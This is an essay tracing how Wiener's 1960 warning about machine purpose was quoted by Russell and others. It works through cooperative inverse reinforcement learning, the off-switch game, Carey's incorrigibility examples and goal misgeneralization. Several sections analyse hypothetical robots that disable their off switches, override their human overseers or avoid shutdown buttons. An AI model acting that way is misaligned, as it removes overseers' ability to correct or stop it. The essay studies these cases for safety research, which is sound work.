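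Russell cited Wiener's 1960 warning in three publications in 2016, each time to support a slightly different claim, and quoted it in the first two. In June, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he used it to describe AI that becomes "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". The same month, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper Russell co-wrote, opened with the quotation. It called the warning one of the earliest explanations of what happens when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective, then gave the example of King Midas. In November, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) described the risk of irreversibly deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who chose its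 objectives, and said that Wiener had stated this problem clearly in 1960.

The last attribution is only partly right. Wiener did write about irrevocable actions, but his machine only had to be faster than its makers, not more intelligent. Russell's quotations also omit Wiener's explanation that people lack the data to intervene because the action is so fast, so a reader may easily assume that Wiener saw superior intelligence as the obstacle.

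In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays responding to Wiener. Russell named his chapter "The Purpose Put into the Machine". Edge's *Possible Minds* page introduces the chapter with the prospect of superintelligent machines, which Wiener's sentence does not mention. At a seminar for the book, Russell reduced Wiener's sentence to a warning that the purpose has to be the one we desire, "otherwise we're toast", according to the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*. This version applies to every machine, including one that people can easily switch off.

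In the same collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, also credits Wiener with warning of the value alignment problem. But he quotes the passage about the genie that learns and makes its own decisions. There Wiener was worried about what a machine learns to do, which can go wrong even if its makers stated their wishes perfectly. By 2019 people were using "value alignment" for both this danger and that of a misstated purpose.

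The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the danger only through other people's views. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a forum post about that edition, quotes its account of Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig put the problem in the introduction and made the case themselves. They quoted Wiener, defined the value alignment problem and named the King Midas problem.

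*Artificial Intelligence* also says that Wiener began to consider the long-term future of AI after seeing Samuel's checkers program learn to beat its creator. But Wiener had already written most of the warning in his unpublished 1949 newspaper essay, and Samuel's program later gave him evidence for it.

### What Midas leaves out

Russell made it common to pair Wiener's sentence with the story of King Midas, which is not one of the three tales Wiener relied on. Slides from two of his talks, including Russell (2017), have "King Midas, c540 BCE" directly beneath the quotation. By December 2016 the name was familiar enough for Conn (2016) to use it in a title, *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*.

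Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and regrets it when he touches his food, his drink and his family. The wish itself is at fault, because food is one of the things he touches, so anyone who grants the wish exactly will starve him. By contrast, the apprentice's order to fetch water was reasonable, but he could not stop the broom. The father's wish for £200 was reasonable too, since most ways of getting the money would have hurt nobody.

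This makes Midas a clear illustration of a misspecified objective but a poor one of Wiener's other concerns. Midas harms himself and his household, whereas Wiener's generals and factory owners mostly put other people at risk. The textbook's version also omits the question of intervention. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god who granted the wish lets Midas undo it by washing in a river, but the textbook ends the story with his regret.

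The Midas story also lacks anything that searches for clever ways to reach a goal. Midas's touch works the same way every time, and he could easily have foreseen that it would turn his food to gold. Wiener, by contrast, learned from Samuel's program that a machine can find policies its designer never considered. The textbook covers this possibility with the example of a chess program intelligent enough to act beyond the board. If winning is its only objective, such a program might rationally blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking.

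### The standard model

Russell traces the problem to how researchers have defined intelligence. *Human Compatible* gives the usual definition, that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. It places no condition on the objectives. Russell calls the resulting approach the standard model, which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes as designing systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. In his 2017 slides, he adds that economics, statistics, operations research and control theory also take the objective as given from outside. Control theory was Wiener's own subject, and his feedback loops also took the goal as given.

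Russell and Norvig think the standard model works well for chess, where the rules supply the objective. For driving, a designer might start by giving the car the goal of reaching its destination safely. But every journey carries some risk from other drivers, so a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to accept for a faster journey, and how far the car may annoy other drivers or shake its passenger. Designers who get this wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again, but they can't do that once the system is operating in the world.

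In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that a simple system of this kind has already done great harm. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media typically maximise the probability of a click. In his account, they have learned to change users to make clicks more likely, and the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. He acknowledges that some people contributed to this. These are large effects to attribute to a simple algorithm, and the objective can be a bad one whether or not it had them.

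The standard model also affects people's ability to intervene. Russell's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A defender of Samuel could accept all of this, since disabling the switch would be what Samuel called a subsidiary intention.

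Wiener thought we might be unable to interfere with a machine because its actions are fast and irrevocable. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective may itself prevent interference. The two parts of Wiener's sentence, on interference and on purpose, then depend on each other, because giving a machine the wrong purpose can remove people's power to correct it.

Researchers have since stated arguments of this kind more formally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, shows that an agent that simply maximises expected reward can choose a catastrophe over being switched off, if it compares only the rewards of those two outcomes. In the paper's setting, switching off brings a reward of zero for ever, while some states that people would call catastrophic still bring a reward above zero.

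### A game with one shared score

Russell found his remedy in Paris in 2014, while on sabbatical, according to *AI and uncertainty*. He had joined a choir and was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which he was about to rehearse, when he had the idea that the purpose of AI was in some sense the quality of human experience. Nobody can write that down as an objective, so a machine that serves it would have to keep learning what people want and remain uncertain about it.

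He turned this into three principles in Scientific American. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make. He wrote that the uncertainty "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem. The textbook makes the stronger claim that the solution is to put no definite purpose into the machine.

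Part of the method already existed in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward the person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using this alone. A robot that adopted its owner's reward would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of making it for the owner. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the owner does the task as efficiently as possible, but doing so is often a bad way to teach it. Someone making coffee quickly, for example, will not stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

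Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R:

1. A random draw fixes the starting state and a parameter θ (theta), which describes what the human values. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human sees θ.
2. At each step both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H and a_R.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot cannot read θ off a score, so it has to learn from what the human does.
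4. The two actions and chance determine the next state, and the players continue. A discount factor may give later rewards less weight.

Because the players share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

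Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it as 0.75, the middle of that range, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The total is 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The human's two items are then worth 1 and the robot's 100 are worth 50, for a total of 51. Compared with the first case, the human's items are worth 0.04 less and the robot's are worth 3.2 more, because the human's choice gave the robot a better estimate of θ.

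The game is closer to Wiener's rule about two agencies that communicate incompletely about a common purpose than to his famous sentence. It also resembles his proposal that an expert translator teach a translating machine through exercises, since neither requires anyone to write out the whole purpose beforehand.

The game is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision maker, who needs to track only the state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, but this problem was still very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's larger problems, the human taught the robot through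 actions, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

The robot in this game does have a definite purpose, so the textbook's claim that there is none is too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot always has the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human. Its designers no longer have to specify θ, but they do have to specify which values of θ are possible, how likely each one is, and how a person with a given θ behaves.

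### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), also co-written by Russell, applied the same idea to the coffee robot's incentive to disable its switch. The robot is considering an act whose value to the human is U, which only the human knows. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

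Suppose the robot gives the act a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 and 0.4 of being worth −20. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The human allows the act when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting keeps the gain of 6 and avoids the loss of 8. Waiting is therefore better than acting by 8 and better than switching off by 6. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, which the paper writes as Δ, is the smaller of the two:

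Δ = min(6, 8) = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The same reasoning explains why free information cannot hurt a rational decision maker, who can always ignore it. The textbook simplifies the result to a positive incentive "if and only if" the machine is uncertain about the human's objective, but the uncertainty has to be about whether the act is good. For example, a robot that knows its act is worth either 5 or 10 gains nothing by asking.

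The robot's reason to leave the switch alone also requires that the human's decision depend on U. If lightning hit the switch at random, the interruption would give the robot no information about the act, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

Wiener's sentence allows two safeguards, timely intervention or certainty about the purpose. With this result, Russell gives up on certainty and returns to intervention, which his quotations had reduced to a short condition. He argues that the machine itself will have a reason to permit intervention.

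The game gives the robot a reason to listen to the human, but it assumes that the human has the information and time to give a useful answer, and Wiener feared that both would be missing. In the game, the human knows what the act is worth, and the robot waits however long the answer takes. In Wiener's bottle factory, an owner who does not know that sales have fallen would approve another million bottles. And if waiting would lose more than Δ in value, as it might during an attack or while a price is moving, the robot does better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left human uncertainty about the robot's plans to later work.

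### Mistaken humans and confident machines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise a further difficulty. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Whether the robot does better by deferring to the human depends on both its confidence and how often the human errs. In the table, the act is still worth either +10 or −20, but the robot's probability that it is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99. The last column gives the rate of human mistakes, in either direction, above which the robot does better by ignoring the human.

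| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let a perfect human decide | Δ | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

If the robot is 60% confident that its action is good, the human can be wrong four times in ten and still be worth consulting. If it is 99% confident, consulting a human who is wrong once in thirty times loses the robot more value than it gains. As the robot learns more about human preferences, which is what its designers want, it has less reason to leave the off switch in place.

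People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the act's value to her and a larger β (beta) means worse judgment. If β is 5, she wrongly stops an act worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 less than 2 per cent of the time. Suppose a robot knows the act has one of these two values. If it gives +10 a probability of 0.6, it expects about 5.1 from consulting her, and it consults her. If it gives +10 a probability of 0.99, it expects about 8.7 from consulting her and 9.7 from acting, so it overrides her.

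They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the act as the act gets better. A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ². The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. When σ² is close to zero, only the loss is left.

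A designer might try to keep Δ large by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, this lowers the value the robot produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. Because too little confidence makes a robot ineffective and too much makes it hard to correct, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately.

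Russell replies to the problem of confidence that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty" about human values. That is plausible for human values as a whole, but the off-switch game concerns a single act, and a robot can be 99 per cent sure that one act is good while knowing little about ethics. A better defence is that a robot which is rightly 99 per cent sure does more good on average by overriding an unreliable human, as the car does with the toddler. But people cannot easily tell whether a machine's confidence is justified, and they want the off switch for cases where it isn't.

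The robot may also have sources of information other than the human. The paper acknowledges that such a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the first example, a robot that could discover the act's value without help would get the same 6 and would not need the switch.

Russell wrote in Scientific American that machines would have to cope with people who are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and with some who are "just plain evil". He was hopeful because machines can study a vast written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. He also thought that makers would have a commercial motive to align their machines, since one domestic robot that cooked the cat for dinner would ruin the industry. That motive works best for mistakes that customers notice and the maker survives. In Edge, he admitted that nobody yet understood how much more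 harm small errors in alignment would do as machines got better at making decisions.

Critics have also asked whose values the machine would learn. Russell replies in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field plans to install a single universal set of values, and that he does not want to install his own. The machine he proposes would learn what different people prefer. This answers the charge that he wants to impose a morality, but it leaves open what the machine should do when those people disagree. The off-switch game does not address that case because it includes only one human.

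### A wrong sign in the reward

The proofs require the robot's prior, meaning its beliefs before it has observed anything, to be a fair description of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show what happens when a programmer gets part of that description wrong.

In one game the robot chooses between a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one, worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and however much it learns about θ.

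The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time. Each such case loses 50, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but it would carry on under every value of θ it considers, so the human's order to shut down gives it no useful information.

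Samuel had to get one sign right in his checkers program, and the programmers in Carey's game must do the same. Russell's approach reduces what designers must specify, but they still need to be quite sure that what they do specify is right.

Carey then considered a robot that programmers had hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The human can now recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes sound robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit.

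*The Off-Switch Game* had left wrongly specified models for future work. In a later proposal by Russell, Smitha Milli and others, the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicted the human's orders well. Carey objected that a system that detects some kinds of error will still resist correction for the others. His examples show that uncertainty about human preferences protects people only from the mistakes that the designers allowed for. They do not show that other mistakes are common, and he chose the 10 per cent chance himself.

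*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that a robot in the cooperative game will shut down when it should. Among other things, the human must never request a shutdown needlessly, and the robot must know everything the human has observed. Designers can hardly count on either condition. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey a shutdown order on much weaker assumptions, for example that one small piece of code verified by engineers works correctly. Such a system would be closer to an ordinary off switch, and people would still have to know when to use it.

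## The shortened quotation and what it leaves out

Wiener wrote in 1960 that people may fail to stop a machine in time because they lack data. AI papers often print a shortened version of his sentence that omits this reason, so many readers will not have seen it. The sentence has 72 words in Science and 37 in the common short version.

| Part of the sentence | Science, 1960 | Common short version |
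|---|---|---|
| Condition | we "cannot efficiently interfere" with the machine | we "cannot interfere effectively" with it |
| When it applies | once we have started the machine | left out |
| Reason | the action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to intervene | left out |
| Advice | be "quite sure" the purpose is the one "we really desire" | the same |
| Contrast | "and not merely a colorful imitation of it" | left out |

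An ellipsis marks the cut in the middle, but the cut at the end is unmarked when authors put a full stop after "desire", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in their 2016 paper on the cooperative game. The change from "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively" is also unmarked. It hardly alters the meaning, since Wiener wrote elsewhere in the essay about our "effective control" of machines. But it helps in tracing the quotation, because anyone who prints "interfere effectively" probably did not copy the sentence from Science.

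### Where the short version came from

The full sentence was circulating on an AI forum by the early 2010s. The short version seems to have arrived a few years later, through Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley, though an earlier printing may still turn up. Russell's slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* illustrate "value misalignment" with the sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas and the genie's three wishes, but do not quote Wiener. The slides are undated, but they cite a 2014 magazine article, and Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported in June that Russell had recently given a lecture in Cambridge under the slides' title. A year later Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, opened their paper with the short version. It also appears above King Midas's name in Russell's slides *AI: The Story So Far*, which describe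 the cooperative game and so probably date from about the same time.

Those later slides end with a second quotation from the essay, which differs from the printed text in the same small way. Wiener called a forward glance at history "only limitedly achievable", and the slide has "only partially achievable". Either somebody copied both passages loosely, or both came from another version of Wiener's lecture. Loose copying is the simpler explanation, but other wordings did circulate. An online collection of Wiener's sayings includes the war-game passage as Time magazine printed it in January 1960, four months before Science, with "more likely" where Science has "more than likely".

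The slide also makes a larger change, this one marked with square brackets. In the essay, a scientist needs the forward glance to judge whether science serves the ends he cares about. The slide replaces this with "[this work]", which in a talk about aligning AI sounds like a comment on alignment research.

The short version soon spread beyond Berkeley. Gabriel (2020) used it in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* to introduce a discussion of what AI should align with, and Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) quoted it on the first page of *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. A popular online encyclopaedia's article on AI alignment also quotes it as Wiener's description of the alignment problem. All three sources contain the phrase "interfere effectively".

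Other papers quote Wiener's full 72-word sentence. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018), a paper on Aristotle's ethics and AI, also includes the two sentences before it. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of alignment methods for systems such as ChatGPT, quotes the sentence in full too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to whole societies, quotes only "the purpose put into the machine". These few texts, out of hundreds on alignment, show that both versions are in use but not which is more common.

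### What changes without the missing words

The most serious omission is the reason people cannot interfere. Readers who assume that the machine outwits its makers may overlook a remedy. Suppose a company runs a program that deletes duplicate files, and it mistakes two versions of a contract for duplicates. An engineer guided by the shortened quotation would only try to improve the definition of a duplicate. If she knew the full sentence, she could also consider making the program keep deleted files for thirty days, so that the action is no longer irrevocable and the staff have time to notice the mistake.

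In the introduction to his article, Gabriel explains that alignment matters more as computers act too quickly for people to evaluate each action, and he supports this with a quotation from a 2005 paper by Allen and colleagues. Readers of the shortened quotation can miss that Wiener had made much the same point 45 years earlier, in the part of the sentence that Gabriel's version omits.

Even writers who print the whole sentence may not discuss all of it. Shen and colleagues follow it with a comment on matching a machine's objectives to the goals people intend, and do not mention speed or missing data. Berberich and Diepold read it as being about human values, which they consider too complex to state explicitly. Wiener's writing on war games supports a similar view, but he gave a different reason in the sentence. Researchers who work on objectives seem to read both the full and shortened versions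 as statements about objectives.

Omitting "colorful imitation" matters less. The words "really desire" already suggest that people may mistake what they want, although the missing phrase adds that they do so by accepting a purpose that resembles the right one. Gabriel himself makes a similar point when he warns that an objective can be "almost" right and still lead to disaster if a machine pursues it to the limit.

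Gabriel's comparison depends on the quotation being short. He italicizes "really desire" and sets the quotation beside two later statements, one about human values and one about a user's intentions, to show that desires, values and intentions are different targets for alignment. These do differ, since a person can desire something that is bad for him. But Wiener did not distinguish desires from wishes, interests or ends. In the war-game passage he wrote of "what we actually wish for our country" and of every interest we have at heart, though Gabriel lists interests as a separate target. Near the end of the essay he wrote of human ends.

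In the sentence just before the famous one, Wiener blamed bad results on incomplete communication between two agencies that are foreign to each other. Leaving that sentence out makes the problem look like a mistake by one party, who put in the wrong purpose and should have thought harder. On Wiener's fuller account, people might also reduce the problem by improving how they and the machine communicate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar position without quoting Wiener's earlier sentence. They compared alignment to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to choose incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. They argued that with AI the problem comes entirely from a gap in information, because a machine has no prior desires and would pursue the right objective if anyone could write it down.

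Wiener's comparison with the slave makes this less certain. If complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, a very intelligent machine may fail to serve even a purpose that its makers chose perfectly. Readers who know only the quotation, in either version, could conclude that the right purpose is always enough. They could also take "the purpose put into the machine" to mean that a machine contains only what people put into it, which is the belief Wiener attacked on the essay's first page. Leaving out the learning machine hides why Wiener thought designers would be surprised, but it doesn't make the sentence misleading, because the sentence is just as true of a machine that cannot learn, such as a simple bottling line.

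Without the examples of the war game and the bottle factory, it is also harder to tell who "we" are. In the first, "we" are a country with nuclear weapons, and in the second, an owner who wants only to sell his bottles. In an AI paper, "we" sounds like the designers, or everyone. This matters because a purpose that one side in a war really desires may be terrible for the other. Gabriel and Ghazavi address this problem, noting that most technical work on alignment considers one person and one machine, and they ask for systems that reflect many people's views.

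The motives of owners are a different case, because the full sentence does not mention them and the essay barely does. Wiener discussed them in his letters and books. Critch and Russell's classification shows how much of his thinking is missing as a result. They divide large-scale harms from AI into six types, according to who is responsible and what they intended:

1. No single group is accountable for the AI.
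2. The AI has a much bigger effect than its creators expected.
3. The creators expected a big effect, and the AI turns out harmful by mistake.
4. The creators allow harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit.
5. Criminals use AI to do harm.
6. States use it in war or law enforcement.

Critch and Russell mention Wiener only for the problem of purpose, although their scheme covers more of his concerns. The 1960 sentence is mainly a warning about harm by mistake. The factory owners Wiener described to the union leader Walter Reuther in 1949 belong under indifference. An owner can be quite sure that a machine has the purpose he really desires and still throw thousands of people out of work. The missiles Wiener refused to work on in 1947 belong under state use.

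### The case for a short quotation

A reasonable reply is that readers don't expect an epigraph to summarise an essay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to explain why a robot should learn its objective from a person, so they quoted Wiener's relevant advice about purpose. They marked the main cut, cited the source, and kept the condition that people cannot interfere effectively. The full essay takes less than half an hour to read. Russell evidently knew more of it than its most famous sentence, since he ended his slides with its last paragraph.

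This defence justifies the cut but not the altered wording. It also works better for an opening quotation than for an encyclopaedia article, whose readers want to know what Wiener thought. And it depends on purpose being the central point of the essay, but the line that Science printed under the title was about learning and speed, which the short version leaves out.

### Was Wiener the first?

Most of these authors are careful not to claim that Wiener was the first to raise the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the sentence "one of the earliest explanations" of it, and Gabriel and Ghazavi write that Wiener "articulated a version of this challenge". Shen and colleagues go further, crediting Wiener's 1960 paper with having "initiated" the concern about how people could ensure that machines able to match or surpass them act in human interests.

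The idea that advanced machines might endanger humanity predates Wiener. Critch and Russell trace it to fiction, naming Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech writer Karel Čapek in 1920, and they put the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 warnings before Wiener's. Wiener acknowledged his debt to Butler in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that automatic machinery had turned the dominance of machines, which Butler had imagined as a metaphor, into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem".

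Critch and Russell credit Wiener more narrowly, with tracing the risk to the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose. The general idea is much older than computers. Berberich and Diepold point to King Midas and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice as literary versions of the same failure, and Wiener himself presented it as a lesson folk tales had always taught.

Wiener had applied the idea to machines before 1960, in the unpublished newspaper essay of 1949 and in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he described the literal-minded machine. The first edition, from 1950, may have included that passage too. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection on Wiener, Pinker quotes the 1950 edition on a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on the governing machine. The quotation confirms that the first edition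 discussed the governing machine, but not that it discussed the literal-minded one.

The 1960 sentence seems to have connected this older idea to the speed of machines, which may leave people no chance to correct a wrong purpose. None of the earlier texts mentioned here makes this connection. If any claim to priority holds up, it is for this connection, but the shortened quotation leaves out the part about speed.

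Wiener's early warning also doesn't show that he influenced the field. Shen and colleagues themselves write that essentially nobody researched AI alignment for decades after him. They cite a count of papers on the subject that rose from fewer than 20 a year to over 400, with very rapid growth by 2017. The shortened quotation came into use during that growth. Russell had already made the argument in slides from about 2015, using the apprentice, Midas and the genie, without quoting Wiener. He seems to have already held the view when he found a distinguished predecessor in Wiener.

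### Rival readings of Wiener

AI safety researchers and others have found a predecessor in Wiener. *The history of digital ethics* (2025), for example, credits him with warning of AI before the term existed, but the two passages it quotes are about power. In one, from *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled that long before Nagasaki he had seen in automatic machines a potential "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". The other is his warning about people who might use governing machines to control everyone else.

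Historians have also closely studied Wiener's relations with armies and companies, and some of their accounts are unflattering. Steve Heims noted that Wiener toned down his criticism of America in 1954, and according to Peter Galison, Wiener's science came out of the kind of military work he later refused to do.

Writers with political aims of their own have taken the point further. Nemenyi, in Radical Philosophy (2023), considers Wiener's cybernetics the richest philosophical discussion of robots and power since the word "robot" was coined. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Wiener would be "at swords' points" with every military over intelligent cyberweapons. Wiener died in 1964, so this is a guess, but it fits his letter about missiles.

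Writers outside AI research also seem to quote Wiener selectively. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes his call in *Cybernetics* for a society based on "human values other than buying or selling", and compares it with Malcolm X's phrase "by any means necessary". Wiener wrote that such a society would take a good deal of struggle, but he hoped it would be a struggle of ideas. In 1949 he told Reuther that he might look for an industrial group with a decent labour policy instead. According to Pinker, Wiener also denounced communism in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, along with fascism, McCarthyism, militarism and authoritarian religion.

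Far more of Wiener's writing supports the political reading than the reading based on one sentence. The political reading explains the letters of 1947 and 1949, most of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and the gadget worshipers in *God and Golem, Inc.* It explains the 1960 essay less well, because owners with better motives could make the same mistakes. In that essay, the owner of the bottle factory ruins himself, and a country loses a war that its machine has won on points.

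Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* connects Wiener's politics with his physics. It quotes him on the waves of the Charles River. Newton would have thought their future could be calculated from their present positions and speeds. Wiener replied that our instruments never give perfect knowledge of the present, so the physicist has to find out how far imperfect knowledge will take him. To a reader who starts from this passage, the words about lacking data will seem the most characteristic part of the 1960 sentence, and the demand to be "quite sure" will seem rather surprising from someone who built so much of his work on uncertainty.

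Some technical authors value Wiener more for his science than for his warnings. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a mathematical textbook on how machines learn from data, praises his insight into nonlinear systems but finds some of his views incomplete or inaccurate. It argues that the past decade's progress is closer to the aims of his 1940s cybernetics than to those of the 1956 Dartmouth programme, the project usually credited with founding AI. If that is right, Wiener was a forerunner of current AI as well as of the concern about it.

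Pinker uses Wiener to argue against alarm. He finds both a defence of the open society and a dread of runaway technology in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and thinks the first should have eased the second. He quotes Wiener's remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine. In Pinker's view, people in a society where information flows freely notice when a technology does harm and correct it. He points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, because governments and engineers learned from the statistics.

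The quotation supports Pinker's case against the fear that machines will seize power by themselves. It is less reassuring about people, because Wiener was discussing rulers who might use a governing machine to increase their control over everyone else. Pinker acknowledges the warning about fascism but argues that liberal institutions are strong enough to prevent it. Wiener trusted institutions less, and counted armies and corporations among the dangerous machines.

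Accident statistics are a form of feedback, and they work well when each accident is small and engineers can change the design before the next one. Good records of car crashes save lives in this way. Wiener's sentence is about actions that are complete before the data arrive, such as a nuclear war, for which nobody could compile similar records.

Pinker also makes an argument that does not depend on feedback. He imagines an AI that must keep the water behind a dam at a set level and floods a town to do it. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that could rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. For Pinker, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context, so an intelligent machine would not be literal-minded.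 Wiener's bottle factory requires neither brilliant builders nor a brilliant machine, which answers the objection about all-powerful machines. But Wiener assumed that even learning machines would be literal-minded, and he never considered one that understood what its owner had meant.

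## How well the sentence describes today's alignment problem

Wiener's 1960 sentence and the examples around it make four assumptions: people put a purpose into the machine, the machine pursues it literally, the people have a purpose they really desire, and they may be unable to step in before the machine has finished. These assumptions suited machines whose designers wrote the goal into the program, as Samuel did. Alignment researchers now work mostly on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of human writing. Companies use these models as chatbots and increasingly as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step.

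### Purposes that nobody put in

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. The developers then adjust it with rewards, for instance by favouring the answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They choose the texts and the rewards but do not write a goal into the model, so any goal the model has comes from training.

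This leaves room for inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its makers meant to reward. It can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game called CoinRun. Their agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

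The reward could not prevent this because it did not distinguish between the two goals during training. Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, each worth one point. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level would both score 1,000. If the designers had put the coin off the route to the end in 20 of those levels, the agent that seeks the end would have scored only 980, but they would have had to foresee the confusion to do that.

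Wiener's advice would not have helped, because the designers wanted the agent to collect coins, rewarded it for doing so, and could have been quite sure of both. In 1954 he had warned of a related danger, that a learning chess machine might turn into one that does something else, but his 1960 sentence about purpose does not cover it.

Watching a machine isn't enough to determine its goal, either. The CoinRun agent's developers could have watched it collect a thousand coins without knowing which goal it had learned. Gabriel notes a similar problem with inferring what people want from what they do, since many reward functions fit any observed behaviour.

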